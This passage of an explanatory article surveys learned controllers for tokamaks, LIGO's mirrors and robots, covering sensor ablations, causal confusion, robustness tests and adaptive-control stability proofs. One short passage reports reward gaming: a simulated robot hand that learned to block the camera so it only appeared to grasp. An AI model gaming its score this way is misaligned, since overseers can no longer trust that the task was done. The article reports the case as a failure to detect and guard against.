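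Under conventional control at a pressure of 2.3, an instability began after 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. At a pressure of 1.7, the plasma stayed stable. Seo and colleagues describe four experiments with the learned controller. With k at 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted to the planned end. With k at 0.2, the controller was so cautious that it had already cut the beams to their minimum permitted power when an instability approached, and it could do no more. The training had not included this minimum. In the fourth, the machine lost control of the plasma's electric current for reasons unrelated to the learned controller, and the plasma eventually disrupted.

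Four experiments, two of which ended in disruption, are too few to estimate the true rate well. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. Nearly all the earlier experiments that day had disrupted, which is encouraging, but the group did not assign the two methods at random. Seo and colleagues also report that the controller kept the likelihood of tearing low, but they estimated that likelihood with the same network they had used for training. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems right.

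Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to tokamaks earlier. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) introduced a design that learns to command all of a tokamak's magnetic coils. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites 2026 work on three machines, DIII-D, EAST and EXL-50U. The title of the new DIII-D work describes its control as "reconstruction-free". Seo's controller, by contrast, relied on a physical model to reconstruct the plasma's state from sensor data.

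### Steadying the mirrors at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves by measuring changes of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres in the distance between mirrors hung on pendulums. The laser light pushes on the mirrors and can make them unstable, so a controller has to keep correcting their angle. The angle sensors work well at frequencies below a few cycles a second. Between 10 and 30 cycles a second, their signal is mostly noise, and a controller that responds to this noise shakes the mirrors and masks the signals from gravitational waves.

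*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind and LIGO researchers trained a neural network for the most difficult of these control loops. They fitted a linear model to the mirrors' measured response and trained the network on that model. Because the real machine changes as the laser heats the mirrors, they varied the strength of the ground vibrations and the frequency of the instability between training runs. The network did not keep learning once it was running on the observatory.

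Filters separated the simulated signal into frequency bands, and each band received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it met its target. The reward was the product of the scores, so the network could not make up for a noisy band by doing well in the others. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an average of 0.7 but a product of 0.1. The model used the arbitrary units of LIGO's control system rather than physical units, but the researchers derived the targets partly from the limit that quantum mechanics sets on the noise.

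At the observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, the network produced less than a thirtieth of the standard controller's noise between 10 and 30 cycles a second, and as little as a hundredth in parts of that range. The main comparison covered a little over ten minutes, and all the tests together lasted well over an hour. Jonas Buchli told Physics World that the controllers "worked as well on hardware as in simulation".

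That agreement also shows that the fitted model was accurate enough for the network to succeed without using any effect outside it. In simulation, a conventional optimisation method found linear controllers with similar predicted performance, but Buchli and colleagues rejected them for the real observatory because they reacted too aggressively and were themselves unstable. The neural network's main advantage over the best conventional design was therefore that it was safe to use. The thirtyfold figure compares the network with the controller LIGO already had.

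Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) projects that extending the method to all of LIGO's mirror controls could yield hundreds of additional detections a year. The experiment covered one control loop and did not measure any increase in detections.

### Robots

Robots make and break contact with things, and contact is hard to simulate. An important early advance was in simulating the motors. ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, has 12 joints, each with a motor, gears, a spring and its own electronics. The delays in this chain are hard to express in equations. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues recorded less than four minutes of joint movement and trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. They added this network to a conventional simulator, which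 computed the rigid-body mechanics, and trained the walking controller there.

The controller reached 1.5 metres a second on the real robot, about 25 per cent faster than ANYmal had gone before. Controllers trained with an idealised motor, or with motor equations that people had derived and tuned, failed on the hardware. The group therefore used physical theory only for the robot's body, where it was reliable, and used data for the motors.

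Simulation is less useful for tasks such as pushing a memory card into a slot or fitting a belt over pulleys, because success depends on small details of contact. HIL-SERL, a method that Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley introduced in 2024, trains a robot arm on the real task. The controller receives camera images and readings from the arm. A person first demonstrates the task, then watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck. A separate network uses the images to classify each attempt as a success or failure, and its output serves as the reward.

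Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. The group typically tested each task 100 times, and the robot succeeded every time on nearly all of them, though each controller learned only one task in one place. Controllers that learned only by imitating people, from a similar amount of human data, succeeded about half as often on average and took nearly twice as long to complete the tasks. They are a strong baseline because comparing against them separates the benefit of trial and error from the benefit of human help.

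The company Physical Intelligence has applied a related idea to a foundation model for robots. Its model π*0.6, announced in November 2025, learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task. During training, actions that bring it closer than expected are labeled good, and when the robot is working, the model is prompted to produce good actions. This lets the model learn from failed attempts without imitating them.

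The company says this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks and cut failures by about half. It also says the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are a company's claims about its own model, but they are more informative than a short video because a long run includes the awkward moments an editor could cut.

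The academic group that developed HIL-SERL published its code, but the results come from the group's own tests. In an independent test, someone else would choose the objects and the room, define success, and report every attempt. Long-term reliability needs separate evidence. Shanghai AI Laboratory's survey *Physical AI* (2026) has one section on getting from successful attempts to sustained output and another on learning during operation without hiding hardware wear.

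### The results side by side

The trials in this table measure different things, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Machine | What it sensed | Where it learned | What the designers' models left out | Baseline | Result | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider, Reddy and colleagues | Wind acceleration and roll, calculated from flight instruments | On the glider | The shape and movement of thermals | Random turns | Median climb rate 0.35 m/s higher | 49 trials, against 37 |
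| Cold atoms, Tranter and colleagues | Light passing through the cloud | On the apparatus | Interactions among atoms, flaws in the apparatus | Best human sequence | Optical depth about 970, against 530 | 703 tuning trials |
| Quantum processor, Sivak and colleagues | Detected errors | On the processor, after calibration | Drift and errors that calibration missed | Calibration and expert tuning | About 20% fewer logical errors | Five runs on each of two codes |
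| Tokamak, Seo and colleagues | Five profiles of the plasma | On a network fitted to past experiments | The trigger of each instability | Conventional feedback | Two of four experiments ended without disruption | Four experiments |
| LIGO, Buchli and colleagues | Mirror angle | On a linear model fitted to measurements | Slow changes from heating, partly covered by random variation | Standard controller | Over 30 times less noise at 10–30 Hz | Well over an hour |
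| ANYmal | Joints and body motion | In a simulator with a fitted motor model | Delays in the motors | Earlier controllers | 1.5 m/s, against 1.2 | Demonstrations on the robot |
| HIL-SERL | Camera images, arm readings | On the robot, with human corrections | Details of contact | Imitation of people | No failures on nearly all tasks | Typically 100 trials a task |
| π*0.6 | Camera images, joint positions | On recorded demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | Contact, the behaviour of cloth | Earlier versions of the model | Over twice the work per hour on some tasks | Runs of up to 13 hours |

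Direct practice on the machine was most useful where calculation was hardest, as with the cloud of atoms. Where engineers could fit a good model, as at LIGO, the controller worked on the real machine without practicing on it. In every row, people also supplied a great deal, including the cues, the score and the range of permitted actions. No row includes an effect new to physics.

### What a perfect record means

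A robot that succeeds 100 times out of 100 may still fail fairly often. Suppose its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that fails 3 per cent of the time has a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8 per cent, of getting through 100 trials without a failure. This is unlikely but quite possible. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians often set the probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

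p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 such trials the bound is about 3 per cent, or 30 failures in 1,000 operations. At that rate, a factory robot that repeats its task every ten seconds would fail about 11 times an hour. Lowering the bound to one failure in 1,000 operations would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 100 trials raises the bound from about 3 per cent to about 4.7 per cent.

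The 3 per cent figure is an upper bound. HIL-SERL's true failure rates may be far lower, but 100 trials are too few to establish that. Pooling the trials from ten tasks would give a tighter bound on the average failure rate, though one task could still be much less reliable than the others.

A similar rule applies to continuous operation. If interruptions occur at a constant average rate and none occurs in t hours, the upper bound on that rate is about 3/t per hour. Making espresso for 13 hours without interruption is therefore consistent with an interruption about every four hours, and running for one hour at LIGO without losing control of the mirrors is consistent with about three losses an hour. The actual rate at LIGO is probably much lower, since the controller also did well in simulation, but an observatory that runs for months needs longer tests.

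The trials also have to be independent and representative of the conditions in which the machine will work. Inserting the same memory card a hundred times in one afternoon is closer to repeating one test than to running a hundred different ones. Reporting only the best of several controllers can also mislead. If a laboratory trains 20 controllers that each fail 3 per cent of the time and tests each one 100 times, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one will have a perfect record. That controller's 100 successes would not support the 3 per cent bound, so the laboratory would have to test it again in new trials. Even then, the bound would apply only while conditions stayed the same. A worn gripper or a new supplier's memory cards could change the failure rate.

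## Does giving a learner more sensors help?

A sensor in a robot's fingers might detect a worn gripper before the robot starts dropping things. With unlimited data, adding such a sensor can't lower the best performance that a controller could achieve. If x stands for the readings the controller already receives and z for the new one, then

best average score using x and z ≥ best average score using x alone

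because any controller that uses x alone could also receive z and ignore it.

Suppose a robot has to lift cans that look identical. Half are empty and the other half are filled with marbles. An empty can needs a grip strength of 4 on some scale, and a full one needs 8. With only a camera, the controller minimizes its squared error by using 6 every time, which is wrong by 2 for every can. If the robot can also measure each can's weight, it can use 4 or 8 as needed. If the extra sensor measures the humidity of the room instead, the best controller ignores it and still uses 6.

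The argument assumes that the sensor adds information and changes nothing else, such as fingertip friction. It is also about the best possible controller, which a learner with limited data may not find.

### Matching ten results by chance

Suppose a robot makes 10 attempts at a task, each ending in success or failure, and a learner looks for a sensor that predicts the result. There are 1,000 on-off sensors, all irrelevant, and they behave like independent coin flips. The probability that a given sensor matches all ten results is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that at least one of them does is

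1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62

Sensors that are wrong every time would look just as useful, and including them raises the figure to 86 per cent. On the next attempt, the chosen sensor has an even chance of being right.

More attempts soon solve this problem if the learner considers one sensor at a time. With 1,000 sensors, the probability that any of them matches every result by chance is about 0.1 per cent after 20 attempts. Keeping that probability below 5 per cent takes 15 attempts with 1,000 sensors and only 25 with a million.

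But most learners combine sensors. A thousand sensors form 499,500 pairs, and the rule "success when the two agree" will fit all ten results for about 488 of them, on average. A weighted sum of all 1,000 readings can almost always reproduce any ten results exactly. The learner then needs either many more attempts or an inductive bias towards rules that use few sensors.

### Touch and sound

Many robots learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and the controller learns to reproduce their actions from the sensor readings at the time. To measure what a sensor contributes, researchers retrain the controller on the same demonstrations without that sensor's readings, a method called ablation.

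Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, using a robot arm with pressure-sensitive pads on its fingers and a camera on its wrist. Two other cameras stayed on throughout. The table gives the number of successes in 60 attempts.

| Task | Neither sensor | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
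| Inserting a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

Each sensor helped on its own, and touch helped more. But adding the wrist camera to a robot that already had touch lowered the number of successes on two of the three tasks. The larger drop, on the bag task, is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 8, so it may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained each controller only once and say the cause is unresolved. On a simpler task, putting a rigid block in a box, the robot succeeded 15 times out of 25 with or without touch.

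In *TacO* (2026), Zorin, Si and colleagues tested six touch sensors on cans like those in the example above. Controllers without touch tended to choose an average grip, while those with touch learned different grips for light and heavy cans. Most of the sensors improved the success rate, but one lowered it from 19 in 20 to 16 in 20. The way the network processed the readings also mattered. When it treated the readings from one pad as a picture instead of a list of numbers, success fell from 85 per cent to between 45 and 50 per cent, which was worse than with no touch readings. Each controller made only 10 to 20 attempts, so the smaller differences mean little.

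The sensors also changed the robot physically. Even when the controllers received no touch readings, robots with high-friction sensors on their fingers moved the can successfully 81 per cent of the time, against 62.5 per cent for those with slippery ones. In a task that required turning a container against the table, robots with slippery sensors succeeded 60 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for those with high-friction ones. Comparing robots with and without sensors would therefore mix the effect of the touch readings with the effect of the sensor material. Zorin and colleagues avoided this by leaving the sensors on whether or not the controller received their readings.

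In a simulated assembly task, adding touch made performance clearly worse until the training changed. Ouyang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction*, trained each version of their network three times and tested it 100 times after each training. The average success rate was 42.7 per cent with cameras alone and 33.7 per cent with simulated touch images added. When they also trained the network to predict how the touch images would change over the next two actions, success rose to 59.0 per cent. With the prediction task but no touch input, the rate was 42.3 per cent. The touch images therefore contained useful information that the network did not use when it was trained only to imitate demonstrations.

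Touch improved a real robot's performance even when the model wasn't trained to predict it. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports average scores of 26 per cent with vision alone, 42 per cent with touch added, and 70 per cent when the model also learned to predict future touch. A robot may also benefit from touch readings that it has only during training. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), training with touch raised the average success rate of camera-only robots from 50 to 72.5 per cent.

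More data helps too. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), a controller with touch succeeded 43 per cent of the time after training on expert demonstrations, and 79.5 per cent after two rounds of additional training runs generated by a world model. It did better than the version without touch at every stage.

General-purpose models can also use touch. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) gives examples of OpenAI's model controlling a robot with and without touch images. In one task, success rose from 30 to 90 per cent with touch. But these examples come from tasks that touch improved, so they don't show the average benefit.

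Sound can serve a similar purpose at low cost. In *ManiWAV*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2024) put a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations through solid objects, in a robot's finger. The microphone raised the robot's success at wiping a whiteboard from 8 in 20 attempts to 17 in 20, because the camera could not show clearly whether the eraser was touching the board. In another task, the robot had to pick out the rough side of Velcro tape by sliding a finger along it. It chose correctly 9 times out of 10 with the contact microphone, but only 3 times out of 10 with either an ordinary microphone mounted on the camera or no sound.

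Liu and colleagues also varied how much sound the controller received. The robot had to shake a cup to find out whether it contained dice, and pour them out if it did. With the last two or three seconds of sound, the robot poured successfully every time. With one second, it succeeded 30 per cent of the time, because the recording often left out part of the shake. With ten seconds, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, although the longer recording contained everything in the shorter ones. They think the longer input made the task harder to learn. They had only 145 demonstrations and ran about a dozen tests per version.

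### What a walking robot needs to sense

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, looked for sensors that a simulated four-legged robot could do without. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the robot from nine kinds of reading, 64 numbers in all, and then measured how strongly each number influenced the network's actions. Four of the nine kinds accounted for about 80 per cent of the total influence: the joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the body's linear and angular velocity.

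Yu and colleagues then trained new controllers using only the important readings for each skill. These achieved 94.7 per cent of the full controllers' performance at getting up after a fall, 99.1 per cent at trotting and 93.7 per cent at bounding. With only the other five kinds of reading, the robot trotted at 11.7 per cent of the full controller's speed and bounded at 5.9 per cent. The robot also learned to pace and gallop using only the four important kinds.

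The reduced controllers started training from hand-picked poses and the full ones from random poses, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the sensors. A low-ranked reading can also contain useful information. Foot positions ranked low, for example, but the robot can calculate them from its joint angles. On a real robot, removing such duplicates would save money and leave fewer sensors that could fail.

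### Copying the brake light

Extra sensors can mislead a learner even when it has plenty of data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined car. One controller learns to imitate a driver from images of the road. Another also gets images of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second controller learns to brake when the light is on, so it drives badly.

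Suppose a recording of a human driver contains 20 stops in 10,000 frames. At each stop the driver brakes for 10 frames, and the brake light comes on one frame after the braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong for two frames per stop, or 40 in all, so it matches the driver in 99.6 per cent of frames. A rule that looks for pedestrians, but starts braking two frames before the driver and stops one frame after, is wrong for 60 frames. Training would favour the first rule, but a car that followed it would never brake, because the light would never come on.

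Five new attempts would rule out most of the sensors that had matched ten results by chance. But new recordings of the same driver would not rule out the light, because its relation to the braking holds in every recording. The relation fails only when the controller takes over from the driver. A good controller could still ignore the light, as it could any extra sensor, but the training score measures agreement with the driver, not safe driving.

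De Haan and colleagues tested whether an extra input can make a learner perform worse. They trained controllers to imitate a demonstrator in two simulated control tasks and three video games. Some controllers also saw the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. All the controllers predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on data held back from training. When they had to act for themselves, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but lowered the game score.

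They also point to an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A controller that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that did not. But it drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Past readings can reveal a hidden quantity such as the spring's velocity. But in imitation learning they also reveal the demonstrator's last action, and repeating it is usually right.

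### Finding causes by intervention

An intervention sets a quantity from outside instead of waiting for it to change. In the recording, the driver was braking in 180 of the 200 frames with the light on, or 90 per cent. If somebody switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would ignore it and be braking in only about 2 per cent of those frames, the same as in the whole recording. The difference shows that the light doesn't cause the braking.

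De Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a method. Let G be a list of ones and zeros, one for each input. The controller is

π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its one or zero, so that a zero hides the input. During training, G changes at random, and a single network f learns to act with every possible selection of inputs. The program then runs the controller with different selections and records the total reward from each run. From these results it estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and it keeps the inputs that help.

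There are about a billion ways to select from 30 inputs, too many to try one by one. The program therefore assumes that each input changes the reward by a fixed amount, whichever others are present, so it has to estimate only about 30 numbers. On the two control tasks, the program recovered most of the lost performance in a few tens of runs and correctly identified the previous action as an input to ignore.

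The method can also use an expert's advice on what to do in situations where the selections disagree most. This worked on the control tasks but not on the video games. Both versions need inputs that separate the causes from everything else. Performance fell when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the inputs of one control task. They tested the method only in simulation, and using it on a real road would mean trying out controllers that might never brake.

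Later researchers have tried to reduce the need for such trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading signal, so its method needs only recordings. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary only the state in which a demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input the expert uses, but they tested it on only two simple control systems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the controller towards relevant parts of the image. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) aims to work without the separated inputs de Haan's method requires.

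*CUPID* (2025) shows the problem on a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, either vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background went with the horizontal pull, so the robot often pulled horizontally there even when this made the other book fall. Its success rate rose from 44 to 84 per cent after the researchers identified and removed the demonstrations that were causing the failures.

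*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations include very few. If a sensor has 10 distinguishable readings, for example, five readings in a row can form 100,000 different histories. In one test, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had pressed. After Sobol Mark and colleagues trained the network to report this count, its reports became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the robot's success rate from 56 to 19 per cent.

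An extra prediction task therefore made this robot worse, although a similar one had helped Ouyang's. One likely reason is that two-thirds of the examples Ouyang and colleagues used were corrections by a teacher program or the robot's own actions in runs that included corrections, so the network had learned from situations that its own mistakes produced. Sobol Mark and colleagues had only demonstrations. To remedy this, they gave the controller a few key moments from the past, such as each button press, instead of a long series of images. They report a success rate 70 per cent higher than that of the best alternative on real robots.

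### What acting adds to observing

By acting, a learner can get information that no passive recording contains. If a sensor reports only the distance from the centre, watching the spring never shows which side the weight is on. Pushing the weight to the right does, because the next distance will be larger than predicted if the weight is on the right and smaller if it is on the left. Similarly, a camera can't show whether an opaque cup contains dice, but shaking the cup will make any dice rattle.

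Liu's robot learned its shake test from human demonstrations. A learner that tries actions freely could find such a test unaided, and might even acquire a new sensor, as Layzell's circuits did when they picked up radio waves. It would also quickly learn from its trials that the brake-light rule fails, since a car that never brakes gets a very low score.

Coincidence can still mislead a learner that acts if it makes only a few attempts. Its actions must also vary. A controller that brakes only when the light is on gets no data on what happens when it brakes with the light off, so it must try some actions that go against its current rule. On a real road, some of these trials would be dangerous.

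## Why do learned controllers fail, and what can be guaranteed?

A controller can pass every test and still fail in use, often because it relies on a relation that held throughout training but no longer holds. A car that brakes whenever its own brake light is on has this kind of fault, which shows up as soon as the car drives. Other faults appear only when the surroundings change, such as when someone moves the furniture in a room where a robot works.

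Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used more than 3,000 demonstrations to train a robot arm to grasp objects. With one camera overhead and another on its wrist, the arm succeeded in about 65 per cent of attempts. When they changed the height of the table by a few centimetres, success fell to about 10 per cent. A person standing close to the table made little difference.

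A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the overhead camera is 1 metre above the table, and an object lies 30 centimetres to one side of the point directly below it. If the table's height is fixed, the object's place in the image determines its position. If the table rises by 5 centimetres, the object appears further out. A controller trained at the old height will reach about 1.6 centimetres too far and 5 centimetres too low. Training could not correct this, because no demonstration included a different height.

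### Stress tests of robot policies

Majumdar and colleagues tested two controllers in 12 altered conditions, with at least 20 attempts in each. For the first controller, extra objects did little harm, coloured light and table tops did moderate harm, and a change in height did the most. The second was more vulnerable to blue light and to the change in height. An hour of new demonstrations in each of the three worst conditions raised the first controller's success there by a factor of two to seven. It also helped with light and table colours that the new data did not include.

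Newer models show a similar pattern in simulation. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark changes one thing at a time in standard manipulation tasks. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged 58 per cent success on it when the camera moved, but mostly coped with new lighting. The model that did best under normal conditions fell to 74 per cent across all the changes and to 40 per cent with the camera moved. The most robust model lost 11 percentage points overall. In *JevVLA* (2026), a baseline policy scored 86 per cent on the same benchmark with altered lighting, 73 per cent with the camera moved and 65 per cent when the arm started from a different position.

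In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, models succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time under altered lighting, even when its intensity changed by a factor of 500. But they usually succeeded only when the wrist camera stayed close to its normal position. Moving a camera changes how places in the image correspond to places on the table, which new lighting does not do.

Training with several camera positions does not always prepare a controller for a new one. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a real robot trained this way succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts at a headphone-stand task when the camera was in a new position. Also training it to choose consistent actions from different views raised this to 14 of 30. The same method succeeded in all 30 attempts at a laptop-lid task, which needs less precise alignment.

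Comparing controllers only by the percentage of their original success rate that they keep after a change can mislead. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) mentions a model that kept a larger share than the best model did under some changes, but it had started from a much lower rate. Changes can also occur together, and *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) describes a protocol that combines six. If each change alone left 80 per cent of successes intact and their effects were independent, all six together would leave 26 per cent.

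### Changed hardware and misleading scores

Most of these tests alter the camera images, so they reveal little about mechanical wear. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* describes one group of changes as affecting the robot's appearance or embodiment, but *JevVLA* lists the same group as changes in the robot's starting state. A loose gear instead changes the movement that a given command produces. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* includes errors of this kind.

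A controller trained on one machine may depend on details that its replacement parts do not share. Thompson's evolved circuit and Layzell's oscillators are documented cases of this dependence, as both behaved differently on nominally identical components.

A controller can also get a high score without doing its task. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgements of short video clips. It was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

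Layzell's radio circuits had got high scores in much the same way. In both cases, the search found a way to change the measurement behind the score without producing the intended result. The same could happen with robots rewarded by a program that classifies camera images. One safeguard is to check the result with a sensor not used in training, such as a scale under the box where the robot is supposed to put things.

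### A controller with a proof of stability

Feedback can cause a failure even when the score is sound. Early work on adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run, aimed at autopilots for aircraft that fly in very different conditions (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). By the end of the 1970s, engineers had proved several designs stable, meaning their errors could not grow without limit. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these proofs relied on an assumption that real machines violate.

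In their example, the designers' model of the machine is

dy/dt = −y + 2u

where y is the output and u is the control input. The output should follow a reference model that responds to a command r:

dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r

The controller sets u = k·r − K·y, where K is the strength of the feedback. If K is 1 and k is 1.5, the machine behaves exactly like the reference model. The controller does not have these values in advance, so it adjusts K and k continuously, using the error e = y − yₘ:

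dK/dt = e·y

dk/dt = −e·r

The proof of stability uses a quantity that can never increase:

V = e²/2 + (K − 1)² + (k − 1.5)²

Substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −3e², which is never positive. V therefore never increases, so neither the error nor the settings can grow without limit. V is called a Lyapunov function, and it behaves like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction.

Rohrs and colleagues then added a small lag between the controller and the machine. The machine receives v instead of u, where

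d²v/dt² + 30·dv/dt + 229v = 229u

If u is constant, v settles at the same value. If u changes slowly, v follows about 0.13 seconds behind. Real machines have lags like this in their motors, valves and flexible parts, and designers usually leave the fastest ones out of their models.

In the original model, any positive K is stable. With the lag, and with K held fixed, a standard stability test requires

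31 × 259 > 229 + 458K

so K has to stay below about 17. At that limit the machine oscillates at 16.1 radians a second, or about 2.6 cycles a second. At this frequency the correction arrives half a cycle late, so it pushes the output further in the direction in which it is already moving.

Nothing in the adjustment rule keeps K below 17. Suppose the command is zero and a constant disturbance adds 3 to the output. The reference output is then zero, so e equals y and dK/dt = y², which means K can never fall. Stronger feedback reduces the output to about 3/(1 + 2K), but never to zero, so K keeps rising. By this approximation, K would take about 800 seconds to reach 17 from the paper's starting value of 0.65. When Rohrs and colleagues simulated this case, the output stayed settled for a long time before the system became unstable.

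If the disturbance were a tenth as large, the same rise would take about 100 times as long, or 22 hours. An hour of testing would reveal the rise only if somebody was monitoring K. The 3/t bound on the rate of interruptions would not apply, because it assumes a constant rate, and here the risk grows with time.

A command at the wrong frequency causes instability much sooner. When Rohrs and colleagues used a command of 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), the system became unstable within about 20 seconds. The controller's settings were still in the range that would have been stable if they had been fixed, so adjusting them contributed to the instability. With a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians a second, they observed no instability.

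### The reply from robust adaptive control

Karl Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, offered a different explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant command does not contain enough information to determine two settings. In the original model, the output matches a constant command whenever 2k = 1 + 2K, which holds for K = 1 and k = 1.5 and also for K = 10 and k = 10.5. The controller can drift along this line without visible loss of accuracy until K is large enough for the lag to matter.

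Åström's remedy was to vary the command slowly and strongly enough to determine both settings. If that is impossible, the controller can add small test signals or stop adjusting itself. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had already warned that a varied command does not by itself prevent instability, because the command that destabilised their system was varied enough by the usual measure. The variation has to be at low frequencies, where the designers' model is accurate.

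Other engineers changed the adjustment rule. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues capped K in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013). As K approaches the cap, their rule slows any further increase and finally stops it. They proved that the error then remains bounded for any bounded command, provided that the lag belongs to a certain class. They also simulated the system from the counterexample, with k fixed at 1.5 and K capped at 16.7. It stayed stable under the command that had made it unstable before, but became unstable again without the cap.

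A bounded error can still be large. With a constant command of 10, K kept moving in and out of the region near the cap, and the error never settled. Choosing the cap also requires information about the lag, which the model omits. If the lag were 5 per cent slower, the limit on K would fall from 17.0 to 16.3, and a cap of 16.7 would be too high. An engineer could choose a much lower cap, since the ideal K is only 1, but would still need some idea of how slow the lag could be.

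Newer work on more complicated machines has the same requirement. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that its controller stays stable if the unmodelled effects are smaller than a certain threshold. When the model is a neural network, making it larger may leave less unmodelled but can also lower the threshold, so a more accurate model can come with a weaker guarantee.

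A learned controller can also fail when the rule for adjusting its settings does not account for the machine's physical limits. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019), a simulated aircraft became unstable when the controller obeyed the limits on the aircraft's control surfaces but the adjustment rule did not account for them. If a control surface is already moving as fast as it can, the remaining error is not evidence that the controller's settings are wrong.

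### Certificates and safety filters

A Lyapunov function can still provide a guarantee when the model is slightly wrong, if somebody can bound the error. Suppose a system obeys

dx/dt = −x + w

where w is an unmodelled push that never exceeds δ in either direction. With V = x²/2,

dV/dt = −x² + x·w

which is negative whenever x is further than δ from zero. The guarantee is that x will end up no further than about δ from zero. If the push can be twice as large as the engineer assumed, so can the final error. The effect must also enter in the way the equation describes. The lag in the counterexample does not fit this form, since its effect depends on the controller's own past actions and grows with K.

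A barrier function is designed to keep a system out of a dangerous region. Let h be a robot's distance from a wall in metres and s its speed towards the wall. A filter can allow whatever speed the learned controller requests, up to

s ≤ 2h

The filter limits the robot's speed to 1 metre a second when it is half a metre from the wall, and to zero at the wall. If the robot always stays within these limits, it cannot cross the wall, even if its controller is badly trained.

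Suppose the floor can also make the robot slide towards the wall at up to 0.2 metres a second. The filter must then use s ≤ 2h − 0.2, which makes the robot back away when it gets very close. If the real slide is 0.3 metres a second, the robot could settle at h = −0.05, which is 5 centimetres past the point where it should have stopped. The certificate therefore depends on a correct bound on the slide, an accurate measurement of h, and motors that can carry out the filter's command in time.

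### Fallback controllers

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use the adaptive methods of the time only where they could switch to a stable backup controller or had some other "safety net". Switching to a backup requires a monitor that detects trouble while the backup can still recover the system. In the drifting example, a monitor that checked only the output would react very late, but one that checked K could react in time. The backup must also work from the state the learned controller leaves the system in, and must not share the fault that caused the trouble.

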